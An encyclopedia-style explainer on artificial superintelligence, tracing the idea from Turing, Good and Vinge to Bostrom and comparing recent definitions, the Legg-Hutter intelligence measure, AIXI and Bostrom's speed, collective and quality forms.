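# Artificial superintelligence as a hypothetical successor to artificial general intelligence

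## What is artificial superintelligence, and where did the idea come from?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed human ability in virtually all fields, from mathematics and medicine to negotiation and military planning. People usually discuss it as a possible successor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would roughly match human ability across most cognitive tasks. Around 1950, before either abbreviation existed, mathematicians were already speculating about machines that would surpass their makers.

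### Narrow AI, AGI and ASI

Introductions to the subject tend to describe three levels of AI, with ASI at the top. The lowest level is narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. A spam filter, for example, sorts email well but cannot book a train ticket. Some narrow systems, such as chess and Go programs, beat every living human at their one task, but they still count as narrow AI because they cannot work outside their field.

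AGI would be like a capable new colleague. It could answer customers' letters, do the accounts and learn unfamiliar software within a week, without a programmer rebuilding it for each job. An ASI helping a family with a sick child would diagnose the illness better than the best specialist, design the medicine better than the best chemist, and argue with the insurance company better than the best lawyer.

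El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, give similar definitions, though they set a slightly higher bar for AGI, which must be able to do any cognitive task a human can. They also complain that the literature often uses the terms interchangeably, which makes forecasts hard to compare.

The ladder is a convention, with no unit for measuring the distance between rungs. Writers disagree on the number of rungs. An explainer in the Indian magazine Business Today counts four, with "increasingly general AI" between narrow AI and the human level, but says the scheme is not a standardised technical benchmark. Writers also disagree on where existing systems belong. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane classed generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) as narrow AI in 2025, although researchers at Google DeepMind had classed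 ChatGPT as an "emerging" AGI two years earlier. Part of the difficulty is that real systems are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, an unevenness often called "jaggedness", so they have no obvious place on a single ladder.

### Who coined the word?

Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of "superintelligence" to about 1822, some eighty years before John von Neumann was born. Business Today is therefore wrong to credit von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computer pioneer, with first using the word in the early 1950s. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, traced the word through the Oxford English Dictionary and found that in 1822 it referred to God, as the "Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 it could mean spiritual insight beyond the normal human range, and by about 1876 it had its modern sense of unusually great intellectual power. The earliest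 use Nerlich found in a database of English-language news was in a 1977 article on *Michaelmas*, a science fiction novel by Algis Budrys in which a newsman secretly steers world events with the help of a self-aware AI.

Von Neumann may have been credited with the word "superintelligence" because of a mix-up with "singularity". In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. His account of the conversation does not use the word "superintelligence" or mention machines cleverer than people.

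Von Neumann has a better claim to part of the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which Luke Muehlhauser posted on the forum Less Wrong as lukeprog (2012), collects early texts on the subject, including lectures von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949 about automata that build other automata. He reasoned that below a certain critical size, each automaton can only produce simpler ones, so the process degenerates. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with every automaton producing others that are more complex and more capable than itself. He was describing construction in general and did not compare the automata with human minds.

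### From Turing to Vinge

The fear that machines might one day rule is older still. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler warned that people were building their own successors, and he recommended destroying every machine. Around 1950, people who understood computers began to suggest how machines might come to rule.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size but grows if the pile is larger. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in response. In the small proportion that are supercritical, a single idea can lead to a whole theory made up of further and more remote ideas. He asked whether anyone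 could make a supercritical machine.

A year or so later, Turing was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Turing, who was thinking of machines that learn, said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control.

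Irving John Good, a British statistician, identified a second source of speed in machines that design machines. In a passage from 1959 that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that people could put a sufficiently good machine to work on designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In 1962 he argued that if engineers could match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match that of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

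The version usually cited came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good used this name for a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Because machines would do the inventing from then on, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

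Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Popular quotations often omit this part of the sentence. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for instance, puts a full stop after the claim about the last invention, which makes it seem unconditional. In 1970, Good proposed an association to study the matter, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

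The famous passage gives a slightly misleading picture of Good's paper. The chapter on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of more than fifty pages. Most of the other chapters deal with meaning, memory and "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that fire together, because Good believed that nobody could design the machine without a better understanding of human thought. Some of his technical guesses have aged well, such as his expectation that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and do a very large number of operations in parallel. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

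Twenty years after Good's paper, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a timetable for AI's development. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) counts the 1956 Dartmouth summer study group, where AI research took shape as a field, as the first milestone and lists six more, from a general theory of problem solving to machines with capacities well beyond those of a single human. It also suggests how society might use the extremely rapid technological growth that Solomonoff expected. A later transcriber worked out the dates that his estimates imply. The general theory would come between 1986 and 2035, AI that improves itself five to ten years later, between 1991 and 2045, and AGI, a term that did not yet exist in 1985, between about 2022 and 2076. Each range spans around fifty years, which shows how little Solomonoff claimed to know about the dates. On this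 schedule, machines start to improve themselves some thirty years before they reach the human level, whereas many later accounts have self-improvement begin in earnest only once AGI has arrived.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. In a January 1983 magazine piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He saw this partly as a problem for novelists, who cannot write realistically about a world run by minds they cannot understand.

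Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In the conversation that Ulam recalled, Vinge noted, von Neumann had used the word "singularity" but still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. His forecast, like Good's, was wrong about the date, since the thirty years ended in 2023.

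### Bostrom's two definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these speculations into an academic subject and used the word "superintelligence" where Good had written "ultraintelligence". His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Part of the case rested on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a regular interval, which Bostrom then put at eighteen months. The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them.

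Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) defines a superintelligence more compactly, as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that people care about. The two versions are easy to confuse. Nerlich, for example, gives the 1998 sentence while discussing the 2014 book. The 1998 version uses the best human brains as the standard of comparison and lists abilities that a clever calculating machine might lack. The 2014 version refers only to "humans", which could mean an average person, the leading expert in each field or humanity working together. Good's definition is stricter than both in one respect, since it requires superiority in *all* intellectual activities.

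The book made the word common. Nerlich found that the word's frequency in Google's index of printed books was flat until about 2014 and then rose sharply. News coverage also increased in 2014, then rose very steeply from about 2022, probably because of ChatGPT.

### How superintelligence became the stage after AGI

None of these early writers had the term AGI. They spoke of thinking machines or, later, of human-level AI, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided even that because the field had a record of failed promises. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and others had made similar forecasts. Mainstream AI research had moved on to specific problems with commercial uses, such as speech recognition. As a result, people could no longer tell from the word "AI" that a researcher was aiming at a general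 mind.

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in discussing the implications of fully automated military production and operations. It did not catch on then. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reintroduced it around 2002 and popularized it as a name for the original ambition of AI research.

Once human-level AI had a name, AGI, and became a recognised milestone and later the declared goal of several companies, people naturally asked what lies beyond it, and superintelligence was the available answer. By 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers was dividing the path into three claims: that AI can equal human intelligence, that it can then surpass it, and that it can go on to exceed it by a very wide margin.

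Good's and Bostrom's accounts of superintelligence do not require AGI as a separate stage. Good compared his machine directly with the cleverest human, and his intelligence explosion requires only a system that is good enough at designing its successor, whatever its other abilities. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows the intellect to be a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. His book also covers biological routes, such as selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations, and collective ones, in which many separate minds coordinate well enough to far outperform any single member.

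The idea of ASI as the stage after AGI is therefore fairly recent. It assumes that AI will first become roughly human in every respect and only then surpass humans. But a system with very uneven abilities could be far above humans in most fields while still failing at a few ordinary tasks, and there would be no clear point at which it was only an AGI.

### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and takeoff

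**Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. For example, a laboratory's staff might use a model that writes code and proposes experiments to finish a better model sooner than they would alone. The better model is also a better research assistant, so it contributes more to the next one. The process does not require a single program that rewrites itself, and people may remain involved at every step. Some writers make self-improvement part of the machine's definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for example, reserve "ultraintelligence" for AI that can improve its own architecture. Good instead inferred this ability from the machine's superiority in everything, including design.

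Good expected an **intelligence explosion**, a hypothetical process in which recursive self-improvement raises AI ability very fast and very far. Turing's atomic pile illustrates why recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an explosion. If each gain in ability makes possible a further gain *k* times as large, the outcome depends on *k*. When *k* is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. When *k* is 1.5, the gain after ten rounds is nearly 58 times the first. AI is improving AI in both cases, but only the second leads to an explosion. This simplified model also ignores how long each round takes, and even growing gains would look undramatic if each round took a decade.

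**Takeoff** is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and "fast" and "slow" describe its length. Usage varies a little, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane use the word for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The length of a takeoff is separate from its date. AGI might be fifty years away and lead to superintelligence within a month, or it might arrive next year and improve gradually for three decades.

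## How far above human ability must a system be to count?

Measuring how long a takeoff lasts requires deciding where it ends, and published definitions of superintelligence set very different endpoints. They differ on whom the system must outperform, in how many fields, and by what margin, and on whether it must act on its own.

It is hard to choose which human to compare a system with. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that readers could take companies' definitions of AGI to mean the best human at each task, a random person or an average of all humanity. People also differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, so *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats "human level" as having no well-defined reference point. For example, most adults cannot translate Finnish at all, so a machine that turns it into clumsy but readable English is better than the typical person but worse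 than any professional translator.

Bostrom's definitions leave largely open how far above human ability a system must be. Researchers at Google DeepMind have been more specific in two papers, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tried to quantify the range from simple office automation (AAI-0) to superintelligence (AAI-5).

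| Definition | Compared with | Fields | Margin | Must it act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not mentioned |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", not specified | Almost every field people care about | "Greatly exceeds" | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Every human | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Any | No, autonomy has its own scale |
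| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all fields of human activity | Better than ten years of their work, in a tenth of the time | No separate condition |
| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Humans, with scores scaled to targets such as expert teams | Any task | Better, with no size given | Yes, autonomy is one of ten measured abilities |

### Five levels of performance

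Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and found that all of them stress how many things a system can do, while some leave out how well it does them. They wanted both, and rated the two separately. Their levels of performance are:

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
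- **Exceptional:** at least the 99th percentile. The authors originally called this level "Virtuoso".
- **Superhuman:** better than all humans.

"Levels of AGI" divides each level of ability into a narrow and a general version. It classes the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. It classed ChatGPT, as of 2023, as general but only "emerging". It reserves the name ASI for a system that is both general and superhuman.

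Above the lowest level, the percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a competent system must match the median Finnish translator, not the median person. At the top level, a system qualifies if it beats the best translator, the best tax lawyer and the best chemist, however small the margin. This is still a demanding standard, because no human being is the best in more than one or two of those fields. Morris and colleagues also expect a superhuman system to do some things that people cannot do at all, and they suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as examples.

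How many tasks a system must master to count as "general" remains unsettled. *Levels of AGI* stops short of setting a share, such as 90% of a test, and says only that it will be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people also have gaps. It proposes no test of its own, and argues that one would need new tasks all the time, since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the earlier scheme allows only "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

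Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice people make when they deploy a system. Their second scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels workable but not compulsory. A hospital could use a superhuman diagnostic system only to answer doctors' questions, and the system would still be superintelligent. Chojecki disagrees, and his scale measures autonomy by how many actions a system completes without interruption, so a brilliant system that waits for questions scores badly.

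### Google DeepMind's threshold

*From AGI to ASI* sets a much higher bar. Tim Genewein and thirteen co-authors at Google DeepMind published the report in June 2026 and have since revised it. The co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had earlier worked together on a mathematical definition of intelligence. The report examines how AI might develop after AGI, whenever AGI comes, and what could slow that development.

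For AGI, they borrow the "competent" level and describe it as the median human's ability at most cognitive tasks. This only loosely matches the earlier paper, which meant the median among people who have the skill. For ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must also be at least ten times faster.

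Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, or 2,500 forty-year careers. An ASI would have to do better than that within one year. "Tens of thousands" could also mean 50,000 experts, which would make the total 500,000 person-years. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to a specialised research field or a large corporation.

Large groups are poorly suited to some problems. Ten thousand poets working together, for example, would probably write a worse poem than one good poet. The report therefore compares the system with the best that people could achieve under any arrangement, whether that is one gifted person or a group of the ideal size.

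The definition also allows a single ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A million copies running for a year supply a million working years, ten times the human total in the smallest case. The definition covers both problems that divide neatly into parts and problems that need one better idea. Copies that are individually no better than an expert might meet the standard on the first kind, but would be less likely to meet it on the second.

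The comparison limits experts to 2010 technology because the human standard rises as tools improve. People can do more with textbooks, computers and search engines than without them, and still more with good AI. If there were no limit on technology, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Experts limited to the technology of 2010, two years before neural networks became dominant in image recognition, could not build one in ten years.

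Using a fixed date for comparison has a drawback that the report does not discuss at length. As ordinary researchers get better tools, a group in 2035 might do in one year what would have taken the 2010 group ten. A system that just met the threshold would then be far more capable than people were in 2010, but its lead over the people using it would be smaller.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which avoids this problem. Under it, a system is an ASI when it performs practically as well alone as it does with a large group of humans, where the humans are always people as they are at the time. They reject this definition because it sets the bar even higher, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to keep extending their own abilities. They also find the name misleading, because someone would still have to put the system to work on things that people find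 useful and worthwhile, even if nobody could add anything to its thinking.

Nobody could run the chosen comparison as an experiment, because it would require ten thousand experts, a decade and a way to make them forget everything invented since 2010. It is meant to illustrate the size of the gap, and it does so well. As a test, it could settle only cases in which the machine's lead was so large that it would be obvious without the human control group.

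### What an uneven system does to a definition

Machines improve unevenly across tasks, which makes all these definitions harder to apply. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans points to a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. He argues that a model with excellent average performance can still be hard to use if its users cannot tell where it is weak.

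A system might beat every human at nine kinds of work out of ten but be unable to keep track of a project for longer than a week. Whether it counts as a superintelligence depends on how a definition combines performance across tasks. Morris and colleagues require superhuman performance on most tasks, which the system might achieve, although they declined to endorse a figure such as 90%. Genewein and colleagues require it on virtually all tasks, which the system probably does not achieve.

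Chojecki's scale penalizes lopsided systems. It scores ten abilities from 0 to 1, including planning, memory, tool use and control of a physical body, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. If all ten abilities have equal weight, a system that scores 1 on nine and 0.1 on memory has an ordinary average of 0.91 but a geometric mean of about 0.79. A month later, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) presented a stricter version that takes the worst result within each family of abilities and requires every family to pass a threshold. Under that rule, a system with such weak memory would stay below the next level until its memory improved.

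The numbers are less exact than they look, because Chojecki's placements of present-day systems rest on synthetic experiments and someone must choose the weights, thresholds and reference scores. The labels are also inconsistent. The first version presents AAI-4 as full AGI and puts superintelligence one level higher, whereas *The Geometry of Benchmarks* calls AAI-4 both "AGI" and a behavioural analogue of "superintelligent" performance.

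Judging a system by either its weakest ability or its average ability can mislead. Under the first rule, a machine could transform chemistry and mathematics for years and still not count as superintelligent because it couldn't reliably keep track of appointments. Under the second, people might trust a system classed as superintelligent with a job it does badly. Morris and colleagues think the order in which a system gains abilities also matters for safety, and give the example of one that masters chemical engineering before it can reason soundly about ethics.

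Uneven ability also shortens the step from AGI to ASI, at least in theory. Genewein and colleagues observe that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as AGI. By the time such a system matches the median human at the ordinary tasks it does worst, it will be far above the median at most others. To reach ASI, it would then mainly need to improve in its weak areas and make the large advance from outperforming individuals to outperforming whole research fields.

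Testers cannot easily find the weak spots in advance. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* explains that researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires of a large system, or whether the system computes and keeps them. Its experiment used a small artificial task with two known steps: the network had to work out sums from a board of records, then use one of those sums and information carried over from earlier boards to predict the next board. As it learned to predict, it learned the sums incompletely, and the gaps accounted for some of its wrong predictions but not all. If larger systems behave the same way, which the experiment cannot establish, a failure in one field may begin with a partly learned skill that nobody thought to test.

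### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter looked for a measure that does not mention humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence, according to which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a maze, a chess opponent or a stock market. The environment sends back rewards that tell the agent how well it is doing. The formula then scores the agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and adds up the results:

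**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

- **Υ(π)**, pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- **μ** is one environment, and **Σ** means that the sum runs over all computable environments.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it on a chosen reference computer.
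- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. The program lengths are made up, and real ones would be far longer.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the pattern 010101 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
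| Leave a small maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Win at chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.031, or about 0.11. The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.003, or about 0.33. The generalist comes out three times as intelligent even though it is hopeless at chess, which is why a narrow superhuman system cannot get a high score. A perfect agent would score about 0.41, the sum of the three weights.

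The example also illustrates a common criticism, that the measure gives the easiest problems too much influence. Here the simplest task carries more than 60% of the total weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes this criticism and suggests that an actual measure of difficulty might work better.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score. He called it AIXI, and it works as follows:

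1. It starts with every computable environment as a possible explanation of the world, and considers simpler ones more probable, with the same weights as in the formula.
2. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Explanations that predicted something else lose weight.
3. It works out, for every plan it could follow, how much reward to expect on average across all the remaining explanations.
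4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and returns to step 2.

Suppose that AIXI has two levers to pull and starts by considering countless possible rules for how they pay out. If the left lever pays on every second pull, AIXI soon discards the rules that don't fit and gives the most weight to the simplest one that does. It also tries the right lever if what it might learn seems worth more than the pulls needed to learn it.

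No agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI if AIXI and the score use the same reference computer. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because AIXI maximises the average that the score measures. AIXI need not do best in every environment, though. A dedicated chess program may well beat it at chess, and Genewein and colleagues expect AIXI to come out ahead only as the range of tasks broadens. Hutter also proved that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions with few errors in total, but the proof does not cover actions that AIXI never takes.

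*From AGI to ASI* uses these results to describe intelligence as a continuous line, with AGI somewhere on it, ASI much further along, and AIXI at the end. The paper does not need to say at which score superintelligence begins, because it claims only that the gap between AGI and ASI is large. It also does not use the score literally. No procedure can find the shortest program for every environment or add up infinitely many of them, so nobody can measure where a given system stands.

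### Objections and replies

The theory's defenders consider it viable even though it is incomputable. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) expected that more tractable measures of complexity would lead to practical tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) agreed that the exact version is unsuitable for evaluating real agents and set out to approximate it. Researchers can also write computable programs that approximate AIXI more closely as computing power increases. Genewein and colleagues take this to suggest that intelligence can rise smoothly with computing power and data. They concede that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains, which makes them more interesting in theory than in practice.

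The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. If the computer in the toy example had the rules of chess built in, the chess environment would need a program of only 1 bit, while the pattern and the maze, which are awkward to express on this machine, would need 4 and 5 bits. The specialist's score would rise to about 0.52 and the generalist's would fall to 0.13, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

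The choice of reference computer should matter little in the long run for an agent that only makes predictions. Any such computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so a bad starting assumption leads to a limited number of mistakes before the evidence corrects it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this usual defence fails for an agent that acts. They constructed a reference computer that makes AIXI consider it very likely that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonably good rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that this belief is false. They also proved that changing the reference computer used for measurement can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or the score of any computable way of behaving arbitrarily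 close to the maximum.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter weakened this guarantee too when they found that, across all computable environments, every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing. They still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a chosen computer.

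Legg and Hutter had suggested choosing the computer by a neutral rule, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats the proposal. Another idea is to allow only computers that a standard machine can imitate with a short program. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. *From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter co-wrote, discusses the matter only briefly. It says the choice is often irrelevant in the limit but may have practical effects, and it recommends training on as much interesting data as possible. It also says AIXI balances exploration and reward automatically, whereas Leike and Hutter found that AIXI does not explore enough to overcome a bad start. Adding a separate drive to explore can fix this, but the score would still depend on the computer.

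Critics also ask why anyone should care about the average over all computable worlds, most of which resemble nothing on Earth. Genewein and colleagues reply that researchers could restrict the sum to tasks of present or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A softer method is to choose a reference computer on which the interesting tasks have short programs, using the freedom that seemed a defect in the previous objection. But somebody then has to decide which tasks are interesting, which reintroduces the human judgement that the formula was meant to avoid. Morris and colleagues left much the same decision open when they declined to list the tasks that make a system general.

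### Is human intelligence general in the first place?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, holds that the whole discussion starts from a mistaken view of human ability. It argues that evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that people are blind to their limits at other tasks. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player of all time. He is good at chess compared with other people, but on this view even he plays it badly, since it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him easily.

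The paper argues that a definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that no popular definition meets all three criteria. Definitions that cover every computable task, such as Legg and Hutter's, are not feasible with finite resources. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because those abilities cover a limited range and so are not general. OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", cannot be assessed because the list of tasks keeps growing. The paper's table of failed definitions lists OpenAI's twice, with a different reason for failure each time, and wrongly attributes one of the entries to Morris and colleagues.

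They also argue that specialists tend to win. The "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning states that no single method is best for every problem, and training one system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. They expect a machine that does both protein folding and laundry to be worse at protein folding than a dedicated system, unless it contains specialised parts. The theorem supports this less than they suggest, because it averages over all problems equally, whereas the Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to simple problems, and some problems come up more than others in real life. Their point about limited resources does not depend on the theorem.

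One proposed replacement for AGI is **Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence**, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks outside the human range. The proposal would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, not by a checklist of things it can already do.

The dispute began before the paper, when LeCun dismissed general intelligence as "complete BS" on a podcast, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In remarks quoted in Analytics Insight's *AGI Debate Heats Up as Hassabis LeCun Clash and Musk Weigh In*, he argued that a general system need only be able *in theory* to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said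 human brains and today's large AI models both come close to that. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible problems, even if their brains could in principle compute anything.

Each side has chosen a standard that favors its own position. Hassabis's standard is easy to meet, since an old laptop with enough time and memory can also run any program, although it does not learn the way a brain does. Nothing could meet the other standard, because most possible problems are patternless noise that no finite machine, including the one Goldfeder and colleagues would like to build, could master.

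Whether the human range of abilities deserves to be called general matters less for superintelligence than the tone of the exchange suggests. Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues all define superintelligence by comparison with what people can do, and that comparison makes sense whether or not the human range is general. The proposed replacement is also closer to ASI than its name implies. A system that can learn to beat humans at any human task would meet Morris and colleagues' top level once it had done the learning, and both definitions allow for abilities that no human has. The proposal judges a system by how soon it could do something new rather than by what it can do now. It includes non-human tasks only if they have "utility" but leaves that word for others to define, so it remains unclear which of those tasks count.

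## What would surpassing humans in every discipline require?

A system could outdo people by thinking faster, combining the work of many minds, or having ideas that no person could have. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Surpassing people in every discipline would probably take some of each, because faster thinking helps little when laboratory work causes the delay, and adding more minds helps little if they are all missing the same idea.

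### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Suppose a tax lawyer needs ten weeks to work through a complicated merger. A digital copy of her mind running a thousand times faster would finish in under two hours, and if a client took an hour to answer its email, the wait would feel like six weeks. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, such a mind might cope with the slow outside world by being very small or living in a virtual world.

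Speed alone may not produce insight. Bostrom (1997) asked in *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. Vinge had asked in 1993, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and expected the strong kind to be profoundly different, though he found it hard to say how.

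The dog example shows the limits of speeding up a dog's mind more than the limits of speeding up a human's. Bostrom noted that any person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper can carry out every step that a computer can. A sped-up person could therefore work through the program of a much more intelligent mind by hand. But that person would only be following the program's instructions, and somebody would first have to find the program.

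A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at work that can be divided into parts. Ten thousand reviewers could check ten million lines of software for faults by taking a thousand lines each. Other work is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner.

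Adding more minds to science may bring poor returns. One commenter on the reading-group post counted important advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had grown about as much, which would mean the extra scientists added almost nothing, and blamed poor organisation, since researchers cannot read or even notice most of what others publish. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, blamed a shortage of easy problems. The first prize-winning experiment needed a sheet of graphene and a few wires, but a publishable one some years later needed several spotless layers in exact alignment.

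The counts were not online for others to check, and lists of "important" advances may include only so many per century, however much people discover. Which explanation is right also matters for AI, because a collective of machines that share information well could escape the problem if poor organisation is to blame, but not if the remaining problems are simply harder.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at the work they can do. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals. Just as a chimpanzee cannot learn contract law however long it is taught, a biologist may be unable to grasp the chemistry of the whole human body in the way a quality superintelligence might.

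Nobody can describe the ability that this form of superintelligence would have and humans lack, so nobody can say whether it exists. Language and mathematics may have been the last big step, with only speed and memory left to improve. Demis Hassabis proposed a partial test, which Genewein and colleagues quote. It would give an AI system the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether the system came up with general relativity. The test is partial because a system that passed would only have matched a human achievement, though one of the rarest.

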